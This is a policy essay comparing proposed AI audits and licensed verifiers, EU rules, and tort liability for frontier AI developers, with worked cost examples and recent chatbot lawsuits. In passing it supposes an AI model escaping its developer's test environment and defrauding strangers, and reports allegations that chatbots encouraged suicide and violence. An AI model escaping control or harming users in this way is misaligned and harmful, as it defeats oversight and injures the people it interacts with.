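The most detailed American plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte. It has support from both parties, and OpenAI backed it in September, but it has not become law. Under the July 2026 text, one assessor judges conformity and another judges adequacy.

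| | Annual audit | Continuing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | "Large": more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | "Very large": more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| What is the question? | Has the developer substantially followed its own safety framework? | Are its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards good enough? |
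| Who may do the work? | A competent third party; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An independent verification organisation (IVO) with a federal licence |
| How often? | Once a year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first? | The developer | The government and the developer, at the same time |

Both categories cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and very large developers need both checks. A developer must meet the revenue threshold as well as the spending threshold, so a company that spent $20 billion on training but sold almost nothing would be exempt from both checks. It would still have to publish a report on each new model it released and tell the government about serious incidents. The exemption is strange because an unreleased model can escape its developer's control or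 be stolen.

The annual audit would be much like the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer could make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and could limit note-taking. The auditor's report would describe any material departures from the framework and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

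The developer could pay its auditor, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The auditor would have to follow "generally accepted" auditing practices, although frontier AI auditing has no settled standard yet.

### What an IVO would do

An IVO would have to decide whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Models that the developer uses only internally also count.

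To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods and measurements. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would decide whether the plan was good enough. This is close to a regulatory market, since the government would set the goal and several licensed bodies could pursue it with different methods. But IVOs would have less power than Hadfield's private regulators, because they would recommend changes rather than make binding rules.

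Under this goal, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1% chance of an incident that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the IVO instead estimates a 6% chance, the expected loss is $60 billion and the model fails.

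No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of such an incident from a 6% chance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire the one more likely to approve. The comparison also adds up benefits and harms regardless of who gets them. A model could pass because its customers gained a great deal, even if other people bore nearly all the risk.

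The bill is stronger on procedure. An IVO would submit its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the government would see the criticism as first submitted. METR, by contrast, gave Anthropic its draft review first. The IVO's report would have to mention any material limits on its access. The developer could redact the public version for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but officials could see the full report and challenge redactions they thought too broad.

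The developer would have 14 days to explain in writing what it was doing about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days. This requirement is a practical way to handle systems that change after an audit.

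### When an IVO finds a serious problem

An IVO that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order would take effect when the developer received it, and would normally cover modified versions of the model too. (Developers would have a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents themselves, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.)

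For less urgent problems, the developer's duties are weaker. It would have to respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill leaves later regulations to determine when it must carry them out. Until the Under Secretary wrote those regulations, a developer might be able to respond just by saying it disagreed. In that case, Bogen's worry about assessments that nobody has to act on would still apply.

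Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A very large developer that denied its IVO access for 90 days could owe $90 million, which is less than 1% of the $10 billion it must have spent on AI over three years to qualify as very large. A company with a strong reason to hide something might accept that penalty, but it would probably worry more about the risk of a court order or an emergency suspension.

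The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, and perhaps to recommend every precaution they can think of, since a recommendation the developer ignores protects them. The risk of losing the licence matters more because the bill would shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

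The bill adopts few of the reforms that worked together in Gujarat. The developer would still choose its IVO, and nothing in the text removes its control over the fee. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. Those assessments could work like Gujarat's back-checks if the Under Secretary ordered them regularly and at random, but the bill doesn't require this. The government's auditors would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were.

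Even if Congress passed the bill soon, the checks would take time to start. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules, and large developers would have to hire their first compliance auditors by January 2028. If the first IVO with room for clients got its licence in October 2027, existing very large developers would have until October 2028 to hire one. The first regular IVO reports might not appear until spring 2029. People who expect models to become dangerous before then will find this slow, but a faster timetable would mean licensing assessors before they had workable methods.

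### Self-assessment and outside checks in Europe

The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act, but it relies on outside assessors less than its reputation suggests. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and lending. Before selling such a system, the company that makes it must check the system and its paperwork against the Act's requirements for things like data quality, human oversight and accuracy. This check is called a conformity assessment.

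For most of these uses, the company assesses its own system. If a bank buys software that decides which customers get loans, the seller can itself declare that the software meets the rules. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need assessment by a notified body unless the maker has fully applied the relevant official standards. A notified body is a third-party assessor that a national authority has designated. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, so this is another auditee-pays arrangement.

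AI in products that already have safety rules follows the procedure for those products. The hospital group's diagnostic assistant would probably count as a medical device. Under the EU's medical device rules, a notified body must assess most software that helps doctors diagnose patients, and it would check the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. The assistant would therefore get more outside scrutiny than the loan software, even though both are high-risk.

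The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for its rules on most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies can't easily show that they meet unfinished standards, but a delay also leaves people without the checks the Act promised.

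Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For the most advanced models, the code of practice calls for independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own tests, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call open for 20 working days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

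The second exception is understandable, since the EU can't sensibly require companies to hire evaluators when none are available. But evaluators are scarce, so a developer that offered a low fee, little access and a short deadline might get no applicants. The exception would be harder to abuse if the Commission asked developers for the terms of each public call and whether any evaluator had rejected them.

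Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's requirements either way. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. The Commission can also order its own evaluation of a model and appoint independent experts of its choosing, rather than the developer's, to carry it out.

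## How does liability compare with assurance and due diligence?

Assurance and due diligence depend on somebody finding a problem before it hurts anyone. Liability doesn't require anyone to inspect the developer in advance. The developer chooses its own precautions and pays if people get hurt.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), the standard comparison, identifies four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about government rules, but the comparison also works for private audits, as long as failing an audit costs the developer something, such as a fine or a lost contract.

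### Shavell's four factors applied to AI

Liability has an advantage when companies understand their own risks better than outsiders do. A regulator that can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. A company that expects to pay for harm can fit its precautions to its own risk. AI developers know far more about their models than any government agency. But they may not know the risk of a catastrophe either, and outsiders sometimes know things that developers don't. A security agency may know which groups are looking for help with a weapon, and an assessor such as METR, which has tested internal models at four companies, may recognise a fault at one company that it has seen at another.

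The second factor, ability to pay, is the biggest weakness of liability for severe AI risks. A company can't lose more than it has, so once the possible harm exceeds its assets, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The small vendor of the hospital group's diagnostic assistant might go bankrupt after one large claim. A frontier developer can pay much more, but it could also do much more damage. Nuclear power has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1957 American law that caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can get. This helps victims get some money quickly, but an accident can do more harm than the cap covers.

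A company may also cause harm and never face a lawsuit, because victims can't trace the harm or because each of them loses too little to make suing worthwhile. For example, someone who loses money to a fraudulent email is unlikely to find out which AI model wrote it, and a biased hiring tool may only slightly reduce each of 10,000 applicants' chances of getting a job. Harm from chatbots is easier to trace because conversations leave a transcript, which has probably made it easier for families to sue chatbot companies.

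Finally, liability is cheaper to run than auditing when accidents are rare. Developers pay for audits every year even if nothing goes wrong, while liability creates court costs only when someone sues. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay in American tort cases (lawsuits over wrongful injury or damage). The figure is about 85% under the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines.

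Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules as well. AI can cause both kinds of harm. Bad tax advice from a chatbot looks like an ordinary accident, with a known victim and a loss the developer can easily afford. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid looks more like a serious hazard, because the victims may be hard to identify and the losses could be more than the developer can pay.

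### A precaution that costs $40 million

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster. The developer could hire a team for $40 million a year to monitor the model around the clock, which would cut the chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $200 million to $100 million a year, so the monitoring would be worth its cost to society.

Whether it is worthwhile for the developer depends on how much of the harm the developer expects to pay for. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

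x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm, and y is the most the company can pay. The last term, min(h, y), is the smaller of h and y.

Suppose the developer is certain to face a lawsuit (q = 1) and can pay only $5 billion. Suppose also that it is strictly liable, so it must pay however careful it was. If it skips the precaution, its expected cost is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. If it takes the precaution, it spends $40 million and still has an expected cost of 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, for a total of $65 million, so it skips the precaution. The precaution would be worth its price only if the developer could pay at least $8 billion.

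Liability still has some effect on this developer. The developer would hire the monitoring team if the team cost $20 million, because the team would save it $25 million.

Now suppose an auditor checks each year whether the team exists, and the developer pays a $50 million penalty if the auditor finds that it doesn't. Before any penalty, skipping the precaution leaves the developer $15 million better off. The expected penalty exceeds that gain if the auditor has more than a 30% chance of detecting the omission.

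| Situation | What does the developer save by taking the precaution? | Does it spend the $40 million? |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay the full $20 billion and victims always sue | $100 million | Yes |
| It can pay the full $20 billion, but victims sue only 30% of the time | $30 million | No |
| It can pay only $5 billion and victims always sue | $25 million | No |
| As above, with a $50 million penalty and a 40% chance of detection | $25 million + $20 million = $45 million | Yes |
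| As above, but the auditor can't observe the precaution | $25 million | No |

A bank that cancels a contract worth $50 million in profit gives the developer the same incentive as a fine of that size. A larger penalty would also make up for an auditor who is less likely to detect a violation. If a law required the monitoring team and set a penalty of $1 million a day, the maximum in the proposed FRONTIER Act, a year without the team could cost $365 million. A detection chance of just over 4% would then be enough to deter the developer from going without it.

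No penalty helps if the auditor can't observe the precaution. An auditor can interview a monitoring team and read its logs. But if the precaution is for senior researchers to think hard about strange test results before they approve a release, the auditor may see only a signed form, which looks the same whether they thought for a week or a minute. Liability gives the developer a reason to take hidden precautions too, because the developer must pay for an accident regardless of what an auditor could see. In this example, however, that reason is too weak, because the developer can pay for only a quarter of the harm.

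Shavell's model therefore favours combining regulation with liability in most cases. A regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the riskier companies will do more than the minimum to avoid paying damages. But if companies can pay very little, or rarely face lawsuits, no company will exceed the standard and liability adds nothing. For AI, this suggests that auditors should concentrate on precautions they can observe and leave developers to work out the rest under the threat of liability. It also suggests that auditors matter most for the largest harms, where that threat is weakest.

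### What an auditor sees and what a court sees

An auditor usually works from records the developer has agreed to show. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to keep to questions agreed beforehand.

A court can demand much more. In American lawsuits, a process called discovery lets each side require the other to hand over relevant emails, messages and test results, and to answer questions under oath. In October 2026, in a trade secret dispute between Apple and OpenAI, a federal judge told OpenAI to produce some documents on a faster timetable and called Apple's worries about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The case isn't about safety, but a family suing over a death can ask a court for the same kind of order.

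Discovery normally comes after the harm, though, and covers only what is relevant to the claim. Courts often let companies keep the documents confidential. Ball also points out that the vast majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement. The public may learn little from a settled case, and later courts get no ruling to follow.

A court, unlike an auditor, must also establish causation. The auditor can report that the monitoring team is missing even if nobody has been hurt. In a negligence case, the victims must show that the disaster probably wouldn't have happened if the team had been there.

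Negligence can give the developer in the example a stronger incentive than strict liability does. If the developer hires the team and a court accepts this as reasonable care, the developer owes nothing after an accident. Its total cost is $40 million, compared with an expected $50 million if it is liable for having no team, so it would hire the team even though it can pay only $5 billion.

The need to prove causation can remove this incentive. The precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, so about half of the disasters that happen without it would have happened anyway. Victims in a civil case usually have to show that the missing precaution more likely than not caused their harm, and a 50% chance falls just short. A developer that skipped a precaution worth $100 million a year might therefore pay nothing, unless the evidence showed how the particular accident happened.

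Causation is even harder to prove when a person chose to cause the harm. A woman is suing OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone who could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Even complete records of the conversations might not show whether the gunman would have carried out the attack without ChatGPT.

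### When careful records help in court

Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, so a company's due diligence records are often important evidence. American courts look at industry customs and standards to decide what was reasonable. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework therefore already have some legal force. A court could treat the framework as evidence of what careful developers do, even if a developer that ignored it argued that it was optional.

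A company can be negligent even if it follows its industry's customs. In a 1932 American case, a court held that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care because its boats had no working radio receivers, although few tugboats carried them. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, if a precaution costs $40 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, a frontier developer couldn't justify skipping it by showing that its competitors skip it too.

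Suppose a patient sues the hospital group over a missed tumour. The group's records could help defeat the claim by showing that it tested the assistant before relying on it and acted when the error rate rose. But the records could also help the patient. The risk register in the example lists the assistant as fairly likely to miss tumours more often in one ethnic group. If the hospital group recorded that risk and then did nothing, the patient's lawyer would have proof that it knew about the danger.

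Some companies will conclude that, to limit their liability, they should write less down or not look for problems at all. This is a poor defence, because a court can find that a reasonable company would have looked. It may still be tempting, because it is harder for a victim to prove that a company ignored a risk if nobody there recorded it. A company can also ask its lawyers to run an investigation and claim that its communications with them are confidential. Auditors can reduce the problem by asking for the records before anyone is worried about a lawsuit.

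Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about documentation. They cite nuclear security research, based partly on interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability. That seems plausible for a company that documented acting on the risks it found, but less so for one that recorded its risks thoroughly and had no budget to address them.

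Even under strict liability, victims may want the records, because a design document can show what the defect was or prove that a safer design was available.

### What changes in the EU on 9 December 2026

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and member states must put them into national law by that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

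The directive also makes these things easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so failing to comply with the EU's AI Act could be expensive for a company. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions, and good test records would help it do so.

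Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost data. Property and data used only for work aren't covered. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic assistant could claim, but a hospital that lost money when criminals shut down its computers could not. A company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This defence may matter a great deal for frontier models, because even their developers don't fully understand how the models work.

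In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the gaps. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025. A business harmed by someone else's AI system therefore still has to rely on its contracts and on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

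### The American chatbot cases

American courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, which would put it outside strict product liability.

An early case went partly against that view. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The company argued that its chatbot was a service whose output was protected speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*). She treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, not the ideas the chatbot expressed. Claims against Google and the founders also survived, according to Tech Justice Law Project, which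 represented Garcia. The ruling didn't decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The largest group of cases is now against OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a sixteen-year-old allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him explicit information about methods. They argue that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. In February 2026, a California court ordered twelve cases to be coordinated, so that one judge handles them together before trial (The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

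OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. The families reply that the company made deliberate design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, that count as product defects. The court had not settled the question by early December. The families have also sued for negligence, which doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users (SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*), so the families may be able to win on negligence even if the court decides ChatGPT isn't a product.

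The allegations now extend beyond suicide. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good reason that its products were safe. The states cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. They also warn that AI agents could commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests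 such agents.

The states' suits give developers a reason to be careful in what they say about safety, because a developer that publishes a safety promise may have to defend it in nine state courts. A developer could have an assessor check its claims before publishing them, or it could make fewer claims, which would leave customers with less information.

None of these cases tests how liability would work after a catastrophe. Most of the private suits concern harm to one person or family, often with a transcript as evidence, and OpenAI can afford damages on that scale.

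### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. He argues that negligence is too narrow a basis for liability. A court in a negligence case would probably ask whether the developer took some familiar precaution, such as a standard test, but would be less likely to ask whether the developer should have released the model at all or spent another year on safety research first. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider those options itself, because it will pay for the harm whatever precautions it took.

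American courts generally apply strict liability only to activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2024) defends the danger requirement but calls the uncommonness requirement ill-advised, because it exempts dangerous activities such as hunting and construction just because many people do them. For AI, the outcome might depend on whether the court considered training frontier models, which only about a dozen companies do, or using AI, which is commonplace.

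Some possible harms are uninsurable, meaning they are so large that no developer or insurer could pay for them. Strict liability doesn't solve this judgment-proof problem, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. Under this proposal, courts would charge developers for the risk of uninsurable harm when a smaller accident happens that could have gone much worse.

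The developer from the earlier example can pay only $5 billion of a $20 billion disaster. At a 1% chance a year, the unpaid $15 billion amounts to $150 million a year in expected harm that the developer has no reason to count. Suppose the same weakness in its model also has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and the monitoring team would halve that chance too. A court could add $1.5 billion in punitive damages to each of these smaller accidents, which would make the expected punitive damages $150 million a year, equal to the harm the developer ignores. Hiring the team would then save the developer $75 million a year in expected punitive damages. With the original $25 million, the total saving would be $100 million, well above the team's $40 million cost.

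This is an ingenious answer to the judgment-proof problem, because the developer pays while it still has the money. But it works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent disasters. If a cheap filter prevented the $10 million accidents but not the disaster, the developer would buy the filter and do nothing to reduce the larger risk.

Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If a jury thought the chance was 6% instead of 1%, the punitive damages in the example would rise from $1.5 billion to $9 billion, which is more than the developer could pay. American law is also an obstacle, because courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in the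 example is 150 times.

### Ball's case against relying on tort

Dean Ball, who wrote the 2025 proposal for private governance, accepts that tort law has a useful role in how people and businesses use AI. But he thinks it is a poor way to govern the development of frontier models, mainly because of cases in which a customer misuses a model and harms someone else.

Ball compares AI to other basic technologies, such as electricity and telephones. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody can sue it over a crime committed using its electricity. Under negligence law, liability also depends on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball argues that this test does not work for a technology as general as intelligence, because almost anything a person might do with it is foreseeable.

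The comparison between AI developers and older industries is weaker than it looks. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for customers who keep making them, whereas a power company can't make electricity that won't run a criminal's computer. Ball's list of safeguards includes resistance to attacks and monitoring for illicit requests, and Ball says that only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility for them. To prove negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, as well as that the harm was foreseeable. Ball also acknowledges that many of the older industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so they were supervised even though they were protected from lawsuits.

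Kierans and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from nuclear power. They think AI companies should keep clear responsibility for misuse, just as nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if their security was inadequate.

Ball's practical objections are harder to dismiss. Lawyers tend to sue whoever has the most money, which may not be whoever is most to blame. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company used Manus in a way that caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if the startup had left out the necessary safeguards. Suing the richer company makes some sense when the startup can't pay, but only if the richer company could have done something to prevent the harm.

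When a developer publishes its model weights, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how the model is used after that. Ball expects courts to compare these developers with companies that keep their weights private and can always take more precautions. Negligence would then amount to strict liability for open models. A court could avoid this by asking what a careful developer of an open model would have done, but it might not.

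Ball also worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first important rules for AI, and that the rules would depend on which cases happened to reach court. One bad ruling could delay American developers by months while they compete with China. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty over liability left vaccine makers, day-care centres and others unable to afford or even get insurance. Many states have since limited damages and raised the standard for scientific evidence, which Ball thinks has made the system more predictable. The uncertainty is real, but a new regulator or private standards body could also make serious mistakes, and courts at least see what went wrong in an actual case.

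The disagreement is smaller for accidents that don't involve misuse. Ball says that if a model escaped from OpenAI's test environment and began defrauding strangers, the company could and probably should be liable. Ball's proposal would therefore protect certified developers only from lawsuits over misuse by other people.

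## Should a certificate protect a company in court, and should certifiers be liable?

Legislators have considered both weaker and stronger protection than Ball proposes. The options range from keeping the certificate out of the trial to letting it defeat the claim even if the injured person could prove that the company had been careless.

### What a certificate could do to one claim

Suppose the hospital group's diagnostic assistant has a safety certificate but misses a patient's tumour, which costs the patient $2 million in lost earnings and treatment. The patient sues the vendor for negligence. A trial would cost the patient $300,000, and the patient would have a 50% chance of winning if nobody mentioned the certificate.

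| Effect of the certificate | What happens in court? | What is the claim worth on average, before costs? |
|---|---|---|
| None | The jury never hears about it | 50% of $2 million = $1 million |
| Evidence of care | The vendor shows it to the jury, and the patient can attack it | Perhaps 40% of $2 million = $800,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court accepts that the vendor took care until the patient disproves it | Perhaps 20% to 40% of $2 million = $400,000 to $800,000 |
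| Cap on damages of $500,000 | The patient has to prove the same things but can't collect more than the cap | 50% of $500,000 = $250,000 |
| Full immunity | The vendor wins | Nothing |

In the row for the cap, the claim is worth less than the trial would cost, so few lawyers would take it. That result doesn't depend much on the percentages, which are guesses. A cap can therefore block a claim in practice, even though it sounds milder than a presumption because the patient can still win in the ordinary way. Caps fall hardest on the people with the worst injuries, and a patient who had lost $400,000 wouldn't notice this one.

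### Ball's offer to developers

Ball's April 2025 proposal would have a government authorise several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. A developer could choose to join one by meeting a heightened standard of care, and in exchange would get protection from tort claims over harm that users cause by misusing its models. Developers that stayed out would keep their ordinary legal risks. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

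The oversight would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball's reason is that developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one model would soon be out of date.

The protection would apply only to tort law, so a certified developer could still face claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. If legislators also wanted the private bodies to check for algorithmic bias, Ball would have them add a matching protection against civil rights claims. This is sensible because it ties each protection to a risk that somebody has checked.

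The patient with the missed tumour could still sue under this proposal, because nobody misused the assistant. A hospital attacked by a criminal who used a certified developer's model would generally have no claim against the developer. Some cases would be hard to classify. If a chatbot's terms of use forbid conversations about suicide and a teenager has one anyway, the company could call that misuse, and the family could argue that the chatbot was defective. A law based on Ball's proposal would need to define misuse carefully, because the outcome of such cases would depend on the definition.

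### California's first attempt

SB 813 originally offered much broader protection. The 26 March version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) required the attorney general to designate one or more private certifiers, which the bill called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. If a certified model or application injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the claimant proves everything else. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

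The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity". In the committee's example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The bill's only penalty is that the certifier loses its designation. In an example from the bill's opponents, a certified armed drone accidentally shoots down a passenger plane and the developer owes nothing.

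The shield also covered businesses that use AI, and the committee thought this would discourage them from looking for problems. A business that examined a certified product and found a danger might later have to explain why it did nothing, but it could hardly be accused of intending the harm if it had never looked.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow, sponsored the bill. According to the committee, Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers and believed that only a handful of organisations were qualified. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, but the bill would still have given it considerable power.

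The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes that version, which stalled in committee on 23 May 2025, according to BillTrack50. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, without the defence or the presumption. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

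### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut will also treat certificates as evidence, but with more conditions. Its pilot is in section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as House Bill 5222. Section 47 replaced a similar section of an earlier bill, SB 5, according to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The section takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, and companies can choose whether to have their models verified.

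A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model. The claim must also concern a specific harm or risk that the state approved the IVO to check. If an IVO had verified the diagnostic assistant only for leaks of patient records, the vendor couldn't use the verification in a case about a missed tumour.

A company loses this benefit if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, if it misled the IVO about something material, or if it failed to make a correction the IVO required. Verification also doesn't help in cases brought by the attorney general or a state agency. If a state accused a developer of exaggerating its product's safety, as several states have accused OpenAI of doing, the developer couldn't use its certificate as a defense.

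The statute lets IVOs help set the safety outcomes, although Gillian Hadfield, whose work on regulatory markets inspired the scheme, praised it in Fathom's announcement as one in which the "government sets the safety outcomes". Each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with the measurements and targets it will use, and the department decides whether to approve the application. Two approved IVOs could therefore accept different levels of the same risk. A jury would need to know which level applied before deciding how much weight to give a certificate.

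The department has to evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, 15 months after it starts, which is probably too soon to show how juries treat certificates. Somebody injured by a verified model in the middle of 2028 would probably not have a trial date by then. The evaluators can count how many companies joined, which at least tests whether such a modest benefit attracts any.

### Is protection worth its price?

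The main argument for protecting certified companies in court is that developers need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. An audit costs money and may turn up problems that the developer would have to fix. Supporters of SB 813 also argued that it would make the law clearer, because a developer would learn what was expected of it before releasing a model rather than from a jury years later. According to the bill's findings, reducing the risk of litigation would also encourage investment.

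The first version offered less clarity than it promised. Although it would have protected certified developers from most lawsuits, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, partly because it didn't define terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm". A developer might therefore not have known how to keep its certificate.

Legal protection may also be unnecessary. The Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers could be enough of a reward. Companies already pay for SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates because their customers ask for them, though neither comes with legal protection. A law that makes audits compulsory, as the FRONTIER Act would for the largest developers, doesn't need to reward developers for taking part.

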